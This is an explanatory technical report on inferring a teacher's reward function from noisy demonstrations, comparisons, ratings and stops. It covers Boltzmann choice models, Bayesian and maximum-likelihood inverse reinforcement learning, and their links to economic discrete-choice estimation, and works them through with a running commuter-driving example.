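# Bayesian and maximum-likelihood inference of a teacher's intended reward from noisy demonstrations and feedback

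## The problem and its basic terms

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what that person does. A learner, usually a computer program, observes a teacher acting, comparing options or giving feedback, and estimates the teacher's reward function. This function assigns each situation, or each action in a situation, a number for how good the teacher considers it. When the evidence is behaviour in an environment that the learner knows or can sample, researchers call the problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward.

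Inferring a reward is useful because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can optimise. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might award +1 whenever the car's speed gets closer to that of the traffic, and −1 whenever the difference grows. This leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting in on the car behind, and each added term has to be tuned against the rest. Recordings of real drivers merging are much easier to obtain than such a reward.

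Real drivers make mistakes, such as braking late or missing an exit, so the learner has to judge how far each recorded choice reflects what the driver wants. It can either pick the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable (maximum-likelihood estimation) or keep a probability distribution over many reward functions (Bayesian inference).

### What there is to copy

A driver on her way home can turn left across oncoming traffic and arrive in five minutes, or go round the block and arrive in six. She would accept two extra minutes of driving to avoid a left turn, so by her own preferences she should go round the block. On most evenings she does, but on about one in four she is tired or distracted and turns left.

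A learner could copy what the driver did, including the left turns she made by mistake. This is imitation learning, and its simplest form, behavioural cloning, just predicts the teacher's action in each situation. The learner could instead copy what she would do if she never slipped, and go round the block every evening. Or it could try to recover the trade-off behind her choices, which is that she will drive up to two extra minutes to avoid a left turn. In a normal week, when the detour adds one minute, the corrected habit and the trade-off lead to the same driving. If roadworks stretch the detour to four minutes, a learner with only the habit still goes round, but one that recovered the trade-off turns left, as the driver would want.

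Some users of IRL want to learn the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention poker programs that could play better against fallible humans by learning an opponent's preference for certain hands. They call this task reward learning and distinguish it from apprenticeship learning, in which the learner uses the teacher's actions to decide how to act.

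### States, actions and Q-values

Most of the literature describes the teacher's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, such as the car's position and the surrounding traffic, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each next state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The reward R(s, a) is the number assigned to taking action a in state s. Many authors write it as a weighted sum of measurable features, so learning the reward means learning the weights. For the driver, the features are minutes on the road and left turns, with weights of −1 and −2.

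A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. Its value is the total reward that it can be expected to earn, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 describes a patient teacher. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted total from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards:

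Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here E stands for the average over possible next states, and V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in the next state. Q and V depend on each other, so a computer has to solve for all their values together. This makes IRL computationally demanding, because the search for a reward that fits the data generally requires solving the MDP repeatedly, as Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

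We can ignore discounting over a six-minute drive. For our driver, turning left then has a Q-value of −5 − 2 = −7 and going round has a Q-value of −6, so turning left by mistake lowers the expected return by one. A learner needs Q-values, and not just immediate rewards, because people look ahead and may, for example, crawl through a bad junction to reach a fast road.

### From choices to an estimate

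The likelihood, written p(D | R), is the probability of the observed choices D if R were the teacher's reward function. Computing it requires a model of how the teacher chooses. The usual model is a Boltzmann-rational teacher, who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times that action's Q-value, where β is the teacher's rationality level. In this report β always multiplies the value, so a larger β means fewer mistakes, and β = 0 means choosing at random. Ramachandran and Amir write α instead of β, while Rawat and Rust divide by a noise scale σ and use β for the discount factor.

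Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the teacher is trying to earn as much reward as she can, and so does not explore by taking random actions, and that her policy does not change over time. Under these assumptions, her choices are independent given the reward, so the likelihood of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices.

A Bayesian learner also needs a prior, p(R), which is its probability distribution over reward functions before it sees any data. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

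p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

The denominator is the same for every reward function and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The probability of a recorded drive also depends on chance events in the environment, such as whether a light turned red. The learner can leave the probabilities of these events out of the likelihood because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

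A learner can estimate a single reward function in several ways. The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function with the highest p(D | R), and it does not use a prior. The posterior mode, or maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is the reward function with the highest p(R | D). The posterior mean is the average of all candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

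A small calculation shows that these can be three different numbers. Suppose the learner thinks the driver would give up 0, 2 or 6 minutes to avoid a left turn, and initially considers 0 the most likely. It has watched her once, when she went round the block and added one minute to her trip, and it assumes that β is 1.1 per minute.

| Minutes she would give up | Prior | Likelihood of going round | Posterior |
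|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.36 |

The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is 6 minutes, because a driver who hated left turns that much would almost never take one. The posterior mode is 2 minutes, and the posterior mean is about 3, which was not one of the candidates.

### Where the problem came from

Economists made this kind of inference long before computer scientists named it. In his 1973 work on discrete choice, Daniel McFadden inferred people's preferences from the options they picked, using the BART rail system, then about to open around San Francisco, as his test case. His Berkeley colleague Melvin Webber recalled in Access Magazine that McFadden forecast about half as many riders as BART did. BART had forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, and the actual number was 131,400.

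McFadden's model dealt with single choices. John Rust extended it to sequences in which each choice affects the next. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), he studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided every month which engines to replace. Zurcher replaced them after a little over 200,000 miles on average, but individual cases ranged from about 80,000 to nearly 390,000. Using ten years of records for 104 buses, Rust estimated by maximum likelihood how Zurcher weighed the cost of an engine against rising running costs, which included the goodwill lost when a bus broke down. Rust had no separate records of upkeep and breakdowns, so he could estimate only their combined cost. In a footnote, he described this as solving the "inverse" of the usual problem of finding the best replacement schedule.

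Control engineers also had a version of the problem, which Bajgar and colleagues trace to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. In machine learning, the name "inverse reinforcement learning" comes from Stuart Russell, who in 1998 posed the task of determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first algorithms. They assumed the observed behaviour was optimal and immediately found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

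Ramachandran and Amir put the problem in Bayesian form in 2007, which removed the need for an infallible teacher. A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled noisy behaviour differently. Their method considers probability distributions over whole paths that match the demonstrations' average feature counts, such as miles of highway or number of left turns. It chooses the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. They showed that finding this distribution is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation under a particular noise model. Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units logged over 100,000 miles in twelve weeks.

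The economic and machine-learning lines of work are closely related. Rawat and Rust show that, under a standard assumption about the noise, Rust's model and the later maximum-entropy models give the same formula for choice probabilities. But the two lines differ in what the noise represents. In the economic model, the chooser makes no mistakes, and a choice looks random only because the analyst cannot see everything the chooser saw. For example, an engine that Zurcher replaced early may have had a fault that the mileage records do not show. In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the same scatter is treated as error. The difference matters for a learner designed to improve on its teacher, because correcting a choice that had a good hidden reason makes things worse.

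Maximum likelihood and related methods have so far been applied to larger problems than Bayesian methods. Rawat and Rust describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Bayesian methods were mostly used on small problems until recently. The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues is the first to learn a posterior over rewards from raw pixels.

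### Imitating the teacher and optimising the reward

How much the choice of reward estimate matters depends on how the learner uses it. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights w, and let μ be a policy's expected discounted feature counts. The policy's value is then w · μ. If the learner's policy has the same μ as the teacher's, the two policies have the same value for any w, so the learner can do exactly as well as the teacher even if its estimate of the weights is badly wrong.

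Abbeel and Ng (2004) built the algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* on this fact. They proved that it performs nearly as well as the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Ziebart and colleagues rely on the same guarantee. In the driving case, a learner that goes round the block on three evenings out of four serves the driver as well as she serves herself, whether she dislikes a left turn as much as two extra minutes or six.

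But the guarantee covers only matching the teacher, including her mistakes, and only in the environment where she gave the demonstrations. Russell's original argument for learning rewards, as Arora and Doshi report it, was that a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless while the reward function still applies. Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 experiment in which Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. The ant trained by an imitation method failed completely. Another, which could train again on an inferred reward, developed a new crawling gait. Economists estimate rewards for similar reasons. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past behaviour alone is a poor guide to the effects of a large tax cut. Researchers instead estimated car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the cut.

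Rewards that predict identical behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. In a new situation, the learner has no demonstrations to match, so it searches for the policy that scores highest on its estimated reward. A reward weight that made no difference during the demonstrations may now determine which policy that is.

The natural measure of error in the inferred reward is value loss, the amount of true reward the learner gives up by acting on its estimate instead of the teacher's actual reward function. Arora and Doshi explain why simpler measures mislead. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the numerical distance between two reward functions can be large even when they have the same best policy. Counting the states in which the learner acts differently from the teacher also misleads, because a single wrong action in a critical state can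 ruin the whole task.

When the detour adds one minute, all three estimates in the table send the car round the block, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Once roadworks lengthen the detour to four minutes, the MLE of 6 still sends the car round, but the posterior mode of 2 and the posterior mean of 3 have it turn left. If the driver would actually give up only two minutes to avoid the left turn, using the MLE wastes two minutes of her time. If she would give up six, using either the mode or the mean leaves her worse off by the equivalent of two minutes.

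## How noisy choices are modelled

The likelihoods in the driver's table came from the Boltzmann model of how a teacher chooses. Maximum-likelihood and Bayesian learners can both use it.

### The Boltzmann formula

Suppose a teacher chooses among options with values v₁, v₂ and so on. For a driver at a junction, these are the Q-values of her actions. For someone comparing two recorded drives, they are the total rewards of the drives. A Boltzmann-rational teacher picks option i with probability

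P(i) = exp(βvᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βvⱼ)

Each option gets a weight, exp(β × value), and its probability is its share of the total weight. Our driver's Q-values are −6 for going round the block and −7 for turning left, and β is 1.1 per minute, so the weights are exp(−6.6) and exp(−7.7). The first is about three times the second, so she goes round the block on about three evenings out of four. Every weight is positive, so every option has a nonzero probability, and a single mistake never rules out a reward function.

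With two options, only the gap Δ between their values matters:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

| β × gap | Picks the better option | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 3 in 8 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 in 4 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 in 8 |
| 3 | 95% | 1 in 21 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 150 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 1 in 22,000 |

Mistakes are common when options have similar values and very rare when their values are far apart. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, so β is hard to set or estimate from choices alone.

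The formula also implies that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, which can lead to strange predictions. If the driver discovers a second way round the block, exactly as good as the first, the formula predicts that she will turn left on one evening in seven instead of one in four, because it now counts going round twice, even though her view of left turns has not changed.

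### Two ways to derive it

Economists derive the formula from the error-free chooser in Rust's model. In the version that Rawat and Rust set out, option i is worth vᵢ + uᵢ, where uᵢ is a random shock that only the chooser sees, such as a gap in the oncoming traffic. The chooser picks the option with the highest total. The shocks are independent and follow a type 1 extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution with scale σ, so the chance that a shock is below x is exp(−exp(−x/σ)). The Boltzmann formula then follows in three steps:

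1. For each option, define Tᵢ = exp(−(vᵢ + uᵢ)/σ). The option with the highest total has the smallest T.
2. Substituting the Gumbel distribution shows that the chance of Tᵢ exceeding t is exp(−t × exp(vᵢ/σ)). This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that happens at a constant rate of exp(vᵢ/σ).
3. When several such events race each other, the chance that event i happens first is its share of the total rate, exp(vᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/σ).

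This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/σ. The Gumbel distribution is used largely for convenience. Normally distributed shocks would be just as natural, but they give no simple formula, so researchers would have to approximate the choice probabilities numerically.

Machine-learning researchers more often start from maximum entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, assume only that the teacher falls short of the best possible reward by some average amount. Among all the choice probabilities pᵢ with that average, they take the ones with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Setting the derivative for each pᵢ to zero gives

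−log pᵢ − 1 + βvᵢ + λ = 0

where β and λ are the multipliers for the two constraints, that the average shortfall is as stated and that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for pᵢ gives a probability proportional to exp(βvᵢ). A larger shortfall means a smaller β. Our driver loses one unit of reward on one evening in four, an average of 0.25, which corresponds to a β of ln 3, or 1.1. (With only two options the average already fixes the probabilities. Entropy makes a difference from three options upwards.)

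Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe a variant that allows for habit, in which the chooser maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default policy. For a common choice of penalty, the probability of option i is proportional to its default probability times exp(βvᵢ). If the driver has turned left at this junction for years, her left turns are then weaker evidence of her preferences than they would be under the plain formula.

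These derivations show which assumptions lead to the formula, but none of them uses data on how people err. People who make systematic errors can violate all of the assumptions.

### Choices that affect later choices

When one choice leads to another, the teacher's current choice depends on what she expects to do later. Researchers use three versions of the model, which differ in how they treat this dependence.

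Ramachandran and Amir apply the Boltzmann formula to optimal Q-values. Their teacher may choose a suboptimal action, but she values each action as if she will act optimally from then on.

The maximum causal entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, applies the same formula to "soft" Q-values:

Q_soft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V_soft(s′)]

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ exp(β Q_soft(s, a))

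The soft value of a state is at least as high as its best Q-value, and the excess grows with the number of good options there. Economists interpret the excess as the gain the chooser expects from picking the best option after seeing the next shocks, while machine-learning researchers interpret it as a bonus for acting unpredictably. Rawat and Rust question why anyone would want such a bonus.

The third version is the trajectory-level maximum-entropy model that Ziebart and colleagues used to model Pittsburgh taxi drivers. It gives each whole path a probability proportional to the product of exp(β × total reward) and the probabilities of any chance events along it.

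An example shows how the first version differs from the other two. A driver can take the ring road home or go through town, where the road soon splits into two streets, and all three routes are equally good. With optimal Q-values, she takes the ring road half the time and each street a quarter of the time. With soft Q-values, the split in town adds (ln 2)/β to the value of going that way, so she goes through town two times out of three and uses all three routes equally often, as she does under the trajectory-level model. A learner that sees drivers use the three routes equally often but assumes optimal Q-values will wrongly conclude that they prefer going through town.

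Rawat and Rust call this tendency to favour paths with fewer branches "label bias", and criticise Bayesian IRL for it. But the bias comes from the choice model, and a Bayesian learner could use soft Q-values instead. Equal shares also may not always be right. Someone who first decides between the ring road and town, and thinks about streets only on reaching town, could well take the ring road half the time and each of the two streets a quarter of the time.

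Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to think that soft Q-values describe fallible people better. A traveller can take a direct train or a route with several changes, which is slightly faster but takes longer if she misses a connection. An error-prone person may sensibly prefer the direct train. Soft Q-values capture this preference only indirectly, since they include no penalty for possible mistakes. They favour the direct train if the model gives the traveller many actions on board that all get her to the right station, but only one good action at each change.

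*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) proves that the causal and trajectory-level models agree when the environment is deterministic. They differ when outcomes are random, because the trajectory-level model maximises the entropy of the whole path. That entropy includes the environment's randomness as well as the teacher's, so the model favours actions with uncertain outcomes. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of each action given what the teacher knows at the time. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) describes the trajectory-level model's problem differently, noting that the path probabilities that maximise entropy may be impossible for any policy to produce in that environment.

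The trajectory-level model can predict that an agent will take a bad gamble, as if the agent could choose to be lucky. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a choice between a safe route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut. The shortcut reaches the goal a step sooner half the time, and otherwise ends in a state worth −100, so its expected reward is about −50. If β is 1 and the agent collects each reward once, on arrival, the model gives the safe route a weight of exp(γ). The lucky shortcut gets ½ × exp(1), or about 1.36, and the unlucky one gets almost zero. The model therefore predicts that an impatient agent, with γ below about 0.31, will take the shortcut more often than the safe route.

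This also distorts inference. In the trajectory-level model, changing the reward for the bad outcome from −5 to −100 hardly affects the predicted choices, so the learner can barely tell whether the outcome is mildly bad or disastrous, however often the teacher avoids the shortcut. Guided Cost Learning, which brought IRL to simulated robot control, builds on the trajectory-level formula, which Gleave and Toyer consider well founded only in deterministic environments.

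### Comparisons, corrections, ratings and stops

People also reveal what they want by comparing, correcting and interrupting. For a comparison, the teacher sees two clips of behaviour, A and B, and says which is better. Applying the two-option formula to their total rewards gives the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to many other signals in a framework they call reward-rational choice. The learner must specify what else the teacher could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for. The Boltzmann formula then applies to the rewards of those behaviours.

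| Signal | The teacher's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clip A or clip B | The clip itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible path | The path itself |
| Correction | Every possible push on the robot's arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | The path so far followed by standing still, or the full planned path |
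| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | The path the robot took, or the path the teacher expected |

The last row is based on experiments in which people praised or punished a robot according to how its behaviour compared with what they expected. A learner that treated +1 as a fixed amount of reward would misinterpret this feedback.

The set of options the teacher is assumed to choose from affects how much the learner can infer. If a teacher pushes a robot arm away from a table and the options include every possible push, the learner concludes that this push was about the best available. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the corrected path only with the original, so the learner concludes only that the corrected path is better. Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner usually cannot observe the options and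 may assume the wrong ones. For example, someone may switch a robot off only because they could not reach its arm.

If signals of different kinds are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply their likelihoods, as it does for repeated choices. Each kind can have its own β.

Some signals call for other formulas. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, present a Bayesian method that learns a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. It uses the Bradley-Terry model for comparisons and a Boltzmann model over optimal Q-values for demonstrations. For ratings it assumes that the teacher forms a noisy impression of a path's total reward and reports the band into which the impression falls. The probability of rating k is

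F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

where R is the path's total reward, the ψs are the boundaries between ratings and F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). With three possible ratings and boundaries at −8 and −6, a drive worth −7 gets one, two or three stars with probabilities of 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. For a drive worth −6, they are 0.12, 0.38 and 0.50. The bands need not be equally wide, so the step from one star to two can mean more than the step from two to three.

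For stops, the method assumes that the teacher's patience runs out. At each step, the chance that she intervenes is

1 − exp(−λ × accumulated mistakes)

In MAVRL's formula, a mistake is the gap between the best available Q-value and that of the action taken. Older mistakes count for less, and a larger λ means a less patient teacher. A learner using this formula can interpret the same event differently from one using the reward-rational formula of Jeon and colleagues. Suppose a self-driving car has two near misses and the passenger then stops it on a quiet road. Under the reward-rational formula, the path so far is common to both stopping and continuing, so it cancels out, and the learner infers that the car's next moves would have been worse than standing still. Under MAVRL's formula, the learner attributes the stop to the near misses.

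Baur and colleagues tested the method in simulation, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. In a grid world with a cliff, ratings alone scored 41, comparisons 59 and a single demonstration 80. All four signals together scored 100, but the combined learner also had more data. With the total number of signals fixed, a single informative type often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, while mixtures did at least as well in the continuous-control tasks.

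They also made the teacher noisier than the learner assumed. In the cliff world, noisier comparisons lowered the combined score only from 100 to 90, but noisier demonstrations lowered it to 38. A demonstration adds a factor to the likelihood for every action in it, which may be why trusting it too much lowers the score so sharply. All the feedback came from simulated teachers, so the results don't show whether people rate and interrupt as the formulas assume.

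Signals also differ in how much they narrow down the reward. When Larian and colleagues compared five signals of each kind, demonstrations left the fewest candidate rewards and emergency stops the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the fewest. One demonstration ranks a path above all its alternatives, whereas a comparison gives only a single inequality, but comparisons can cover paths that nobody would demonstrate. Jeon and colleagues similarly found in their own grid worlds that it was best to ask for demonstrations at first and comparisons later. Both groups treated the teacher as infallible, so the ranking of signals could change with noisy feedback.

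### Mistakes that ignore value

In all these models, the worse a mistake would be, the less often the teacher makes it. But a person who clicks the wrong button, or mixes up left and right on the screen, is as likely to do so in an obvious case as in a close one. The simplest model of such mistakes is a label flip, in which the teacher knows which option is better but reports the other with a fixed probability ε.

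Suppose our driver compares two recordings that are identical except that one drive takes nine minutes longer, and accidentally clicks on the longer one. With β at 1.1, the Boltzmann formula gives this choice a probability of about 1 in 20,000. If the drives differed by one minute in length, the probability would be 1 in 4. Under a flip model with ε = 0.1, the probability is 1 in 10 in both cases.

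The wrong click can therefore strongly affect a learner that fits a Boltzmann model. Each label affects the estimated gap in proportion to the derivative of its log-likelihood, whose size is β times the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. At an estimated gap of nine minutes, one wrong label offsets 20,000 correct labels for the same pair. If the driver labels the pair many times and gets one in ten wrong, and the learner can set this gap freely, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the gap at which the model predicts 90% correct answers. This gap is two minutes, where βΔ = ln 9, even if the true gap is an hour.

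Early researchers on learning from comparisons paid little attention to such errors and often tested their methods on simulated teachers who never erred. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated teachers. The Oracle always prefers the clip with more true reward, and each of the others differs from it in one way. Stoc chooses by the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Mistake flips 10% of the labels. Skip discards pairs in which neither clip is good enough, Equal declares a draw when the clips are close in reward, and Myopic gives more weight to the end of a clip.

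Lee and colleagues tried two leading algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, learning from Skip or Equal worked better than learning from the Oracle. The poor results with Mistake and Stoc probably have different causes. Both algorithms fitted a Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, which describes Stoc exactly, so a wrong noise model cannot explain the poor results with Stoc. Noisy labels carry less information. With Mistake, the noise model was also wrong. *RIME* (2024), a method designed for noisy preferences, still defines its simulated teachers in the same way.

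A learner can allow for both kinds of error. If L is the Boltzmann probability of picking the better option and ε is the probability that a slip flips the label, the probability of a correct label is (1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L). As long as ε is below one half, no label has a probability lower than ε, and a wrong label has less influence as the reward gap between the options grows, because the learner treats the label as a slip. However, the learner will also dismiss a surprising answer that the teacher meant.

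## Maximum-likelihood estimation of a reward

When Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, he sketched a way to search for the maximum-likelihood reward function, but he and Ng used linear programming in their first algorithms two years later. Vroman turned the idea into a simple algorithm and tested it against the alternatives in a doctoral thesis, *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2014).

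### Climbing the likelihood

For a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Guess a set of weights.
2. Solve the decision problem for those weights, which gives the Q-value of every action in every state.
3. Convert the Q-values into choice probabilities and add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the recorded choices. This sum, the log-likelihood, is highest at the same weights as the likelihood itself.
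4. Compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as each weight changes.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction of the gradient, and return to step 2.

Suppose the learner has watched our driver for four evenings, and she turned left on one of them. It knows that a minute on the road is worth −1 to her and that β is 1.1, so it only has to estimate how many minutes she would give up to avoid a left turn. Starting from zero, with a step size of 0.5, the search goes like this:

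| Step | Minutes she would give up | Expected left turns in four evenings | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | −4.45 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | −2.67 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | −2.33 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −2.27 |
| Limit | 2 | 1.0 | −2.25 |

With an estimate of zero minutes, the model predicts three left turns, because turning left is quicker. The teacher made only one, so the learner raises the estimate until the model predicts one.

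Vroman gives an example with several steps per demonstration. A teacher crosses a five-by-five grid once, taking a shortest path to a goal that avoids the puddles. The features are ground, puddle and goal. The algorithm gives the goal the highest weight and puddles a lower weight than ground, because otherwise the path would have missed the puddles only by chance. Under these weights, this exact path has a probability of 0.17.

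The method also works for rewards that are not weighted sums. Vroman's extension takes a separate gradient step on each state's reward, then fits a standard regression model, such as a decision tree, to the updated rewards. The regression generalizes what the learner has found to states that the teacher never visited but that have similar features.

### Observed minus expected feature counts

In the driver's table, the gradient depends on the difference between the left turns she made and the left turns the model expected. The same is true of long sequences of choices if the teacher chooses by soft Q-values. Write the reward as R(s, a) = w · f(s, a), where f lists the features. The log-probability of a choice is then

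log P(a | s) = β (Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

The gradient follows in four steps:

1. When a weight changes, V_soft(s) changes by the average of the changes in Q_soft(s, a), with each action weighted by its choice probability.
2. Q_soft(s, a) changes by f(s, a) plus γ times the expected change in V_soft at the next state. Applying these two rules repeatedly shows that the derivative of V_soft(s) is the discounted total of each feature that the model expects from s onwards. Call this total μ(s).
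3. The derivative of the log-probability of one choice is therefore β (f(s, a) + γ E[μ(s′)] − μ(s)).
4. Now add these terms up over a complete demonstration, multiplying the term for step t by γ to the power t. Each step adds the features expected from the next state onwards, and the next step subtracts them again. Only the features on the recorded path and the total expected at the start remain:

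gradient = β (observed feature counts − expected feature counts)

The cancellation is exact in a deterministic environment and holds on average when outcomes are random. It also requires the γ weights. An ordinary likelihood weights all choices equally, so when γ is below one, the ordinary estimate matches the discounted counts only approximately.

The gradient is zero at the maximum, so the fitted policy makes as many left turns and drives as many minutes, on average, as the teacher did. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore applies to the fitted policy, including its mistakes, but not to a learner that instead picks the best action under the fitted reward.

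Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the gradient for optimal Q-values. For each recorded choice, it compares the features expected after that action with the average over all the actions the teacher might have taken, assuming that she acts optimally from the next step on. The average allows for a mistake in the current choice, but the expected features leave out later mistakes, so the feature counts from successive steps don't cancel. Optimal Q-values are also not differentiable at reward weights where the best action changes.

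Vroman avoids the kinks by replacing the value of the best next action with an average over actions, weighted by their Boltzmann probabilities. The thesis leaves open whether repeated updating with this average always converges. Repeated updating of soft Q-values does converge to a single solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*.

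### Why maximum entropy gives the same answer

The maximum-entropy approach starts without any reward function. It looks for the most random policy whose expected feature counts μ equal the observed counts, μ_obs. To solve such a constrained problem, attach a multiplier θ to each feature's constraint and maximise

entropy + θ · (μ − μ_obs)

For fixed multipliers, θ · μ is the expected return under a reward with weights θ. The best policy therefore maximises this return plus an entropy bonus, and the soft Boltzmann policy does exactly that. Its value is the soft value of the starting state, V(s₀), with β set to one. The highest value that the whole expression can reach is thus

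V(s₀) − θ · μ_obs

The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that minimise this quantity. By the same cancellation as before, the log-likelihood of the demonstrations is θ · μ_obs − V(s₀), which is the negative of that quantity. Minimising the quantity therefore maximises the log-likelihood, and the multipliers are the reward weights multiplied by β. Zeng and colleagues state the result for single choices, and Rawat and Rust note that it holds for exponential families of distributions in general.

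The duality makes fitting easier because V(s₀) is a convex function of the multipliers, so the search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't global. It also gives a reason to use the Boltzmann model without believing that people choose that way, since the model assumes as little as possible beyond the observed averages. But someone who uses the model for this reason has less reason to treat the fitted weights as the teacher's actual preferences.

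Kang proves that no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish the maximum-entropy model from the economists' model of a chooser who never errs, so a good fit does not show which model is right.

### Solving the decision problem less often

Most of the computing time goes into step 2. Rust's method for the bus engines, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has the same structure as the algorithm above. An inner loop finds the Q-values that satisfy the Bellman equation, and an outer loop adjusts the weights. The inner loop usually uses Newton's method, which needs few rounds, but the work in each round grows with the cube of the number of states, so ten times as many states means about a thousand times as much work.

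In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of this. The learner first estimates the teacher's policy from how often she took each action in each state. For Zurcher, this is the share of engines he replaced at each mileage. Once the policy is known, the future feature counts that follow from each action do not depend on the weights, so the learner can compute them once, before the search begins, along with a correction for the hidden shocks. Each action's long-run value is then a weighted sum of known numbers, and finding the weights is no harder than fitting a model of single choices. With K features, the method solves K + 1 systems of linear equations in total, as Rawat and Rust explain.

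This conditional-choice-probability estimator is less precise because the observed frequencies are noisy, especially in states that the teacher rarely visited. In 2002, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira reduced this problem with a method that uses the fitted weights to compute better choice probabilities, fits the weights again, and repeats. If it converges, it reaches the same estimate as the nested algorithm, usually after solving the decision problem fewer times.

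Both kinds of method need the transition probabilities, which are hard to estimate when, for example, a state is a chapter of a novel that a reader may or may not continue. Newer estimators avoid this by learning the future feature counts directly from recorded transitions. Guided Cost Learning saves time by improving its policy for only a few rounds after each change in the reward, and it reweights the sampled paths to correct for the policy not being fully optimized.

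The Google Maps model is the largest published real-world use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. It estimates how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its better routes show that inferred rewards can be useful at this scale, but not that the individual parameters are accurate.

### Tests against other methods

Vroman compared seven algorithms on a 16-by-16 grid divided into 16 square regions. The true reward gave each region a random weight, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. Each algorithm received demonstrations of up to 60 steps, and Vroman repeated the test five times with different numbers of demonstrations. With enough data, maximum likelihood and policy matching earned the most reward. Policy matching minimises the squared difference between the learner's and the teacher's choice probabilities.

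Maximum causal entropy did worse in this test, which is odd because it also maximises a likelihood. It gave the highest weight to the second-best region. Vroman ran it for 100 iterations and the other algorithms for 1,000, so it may not have converged.

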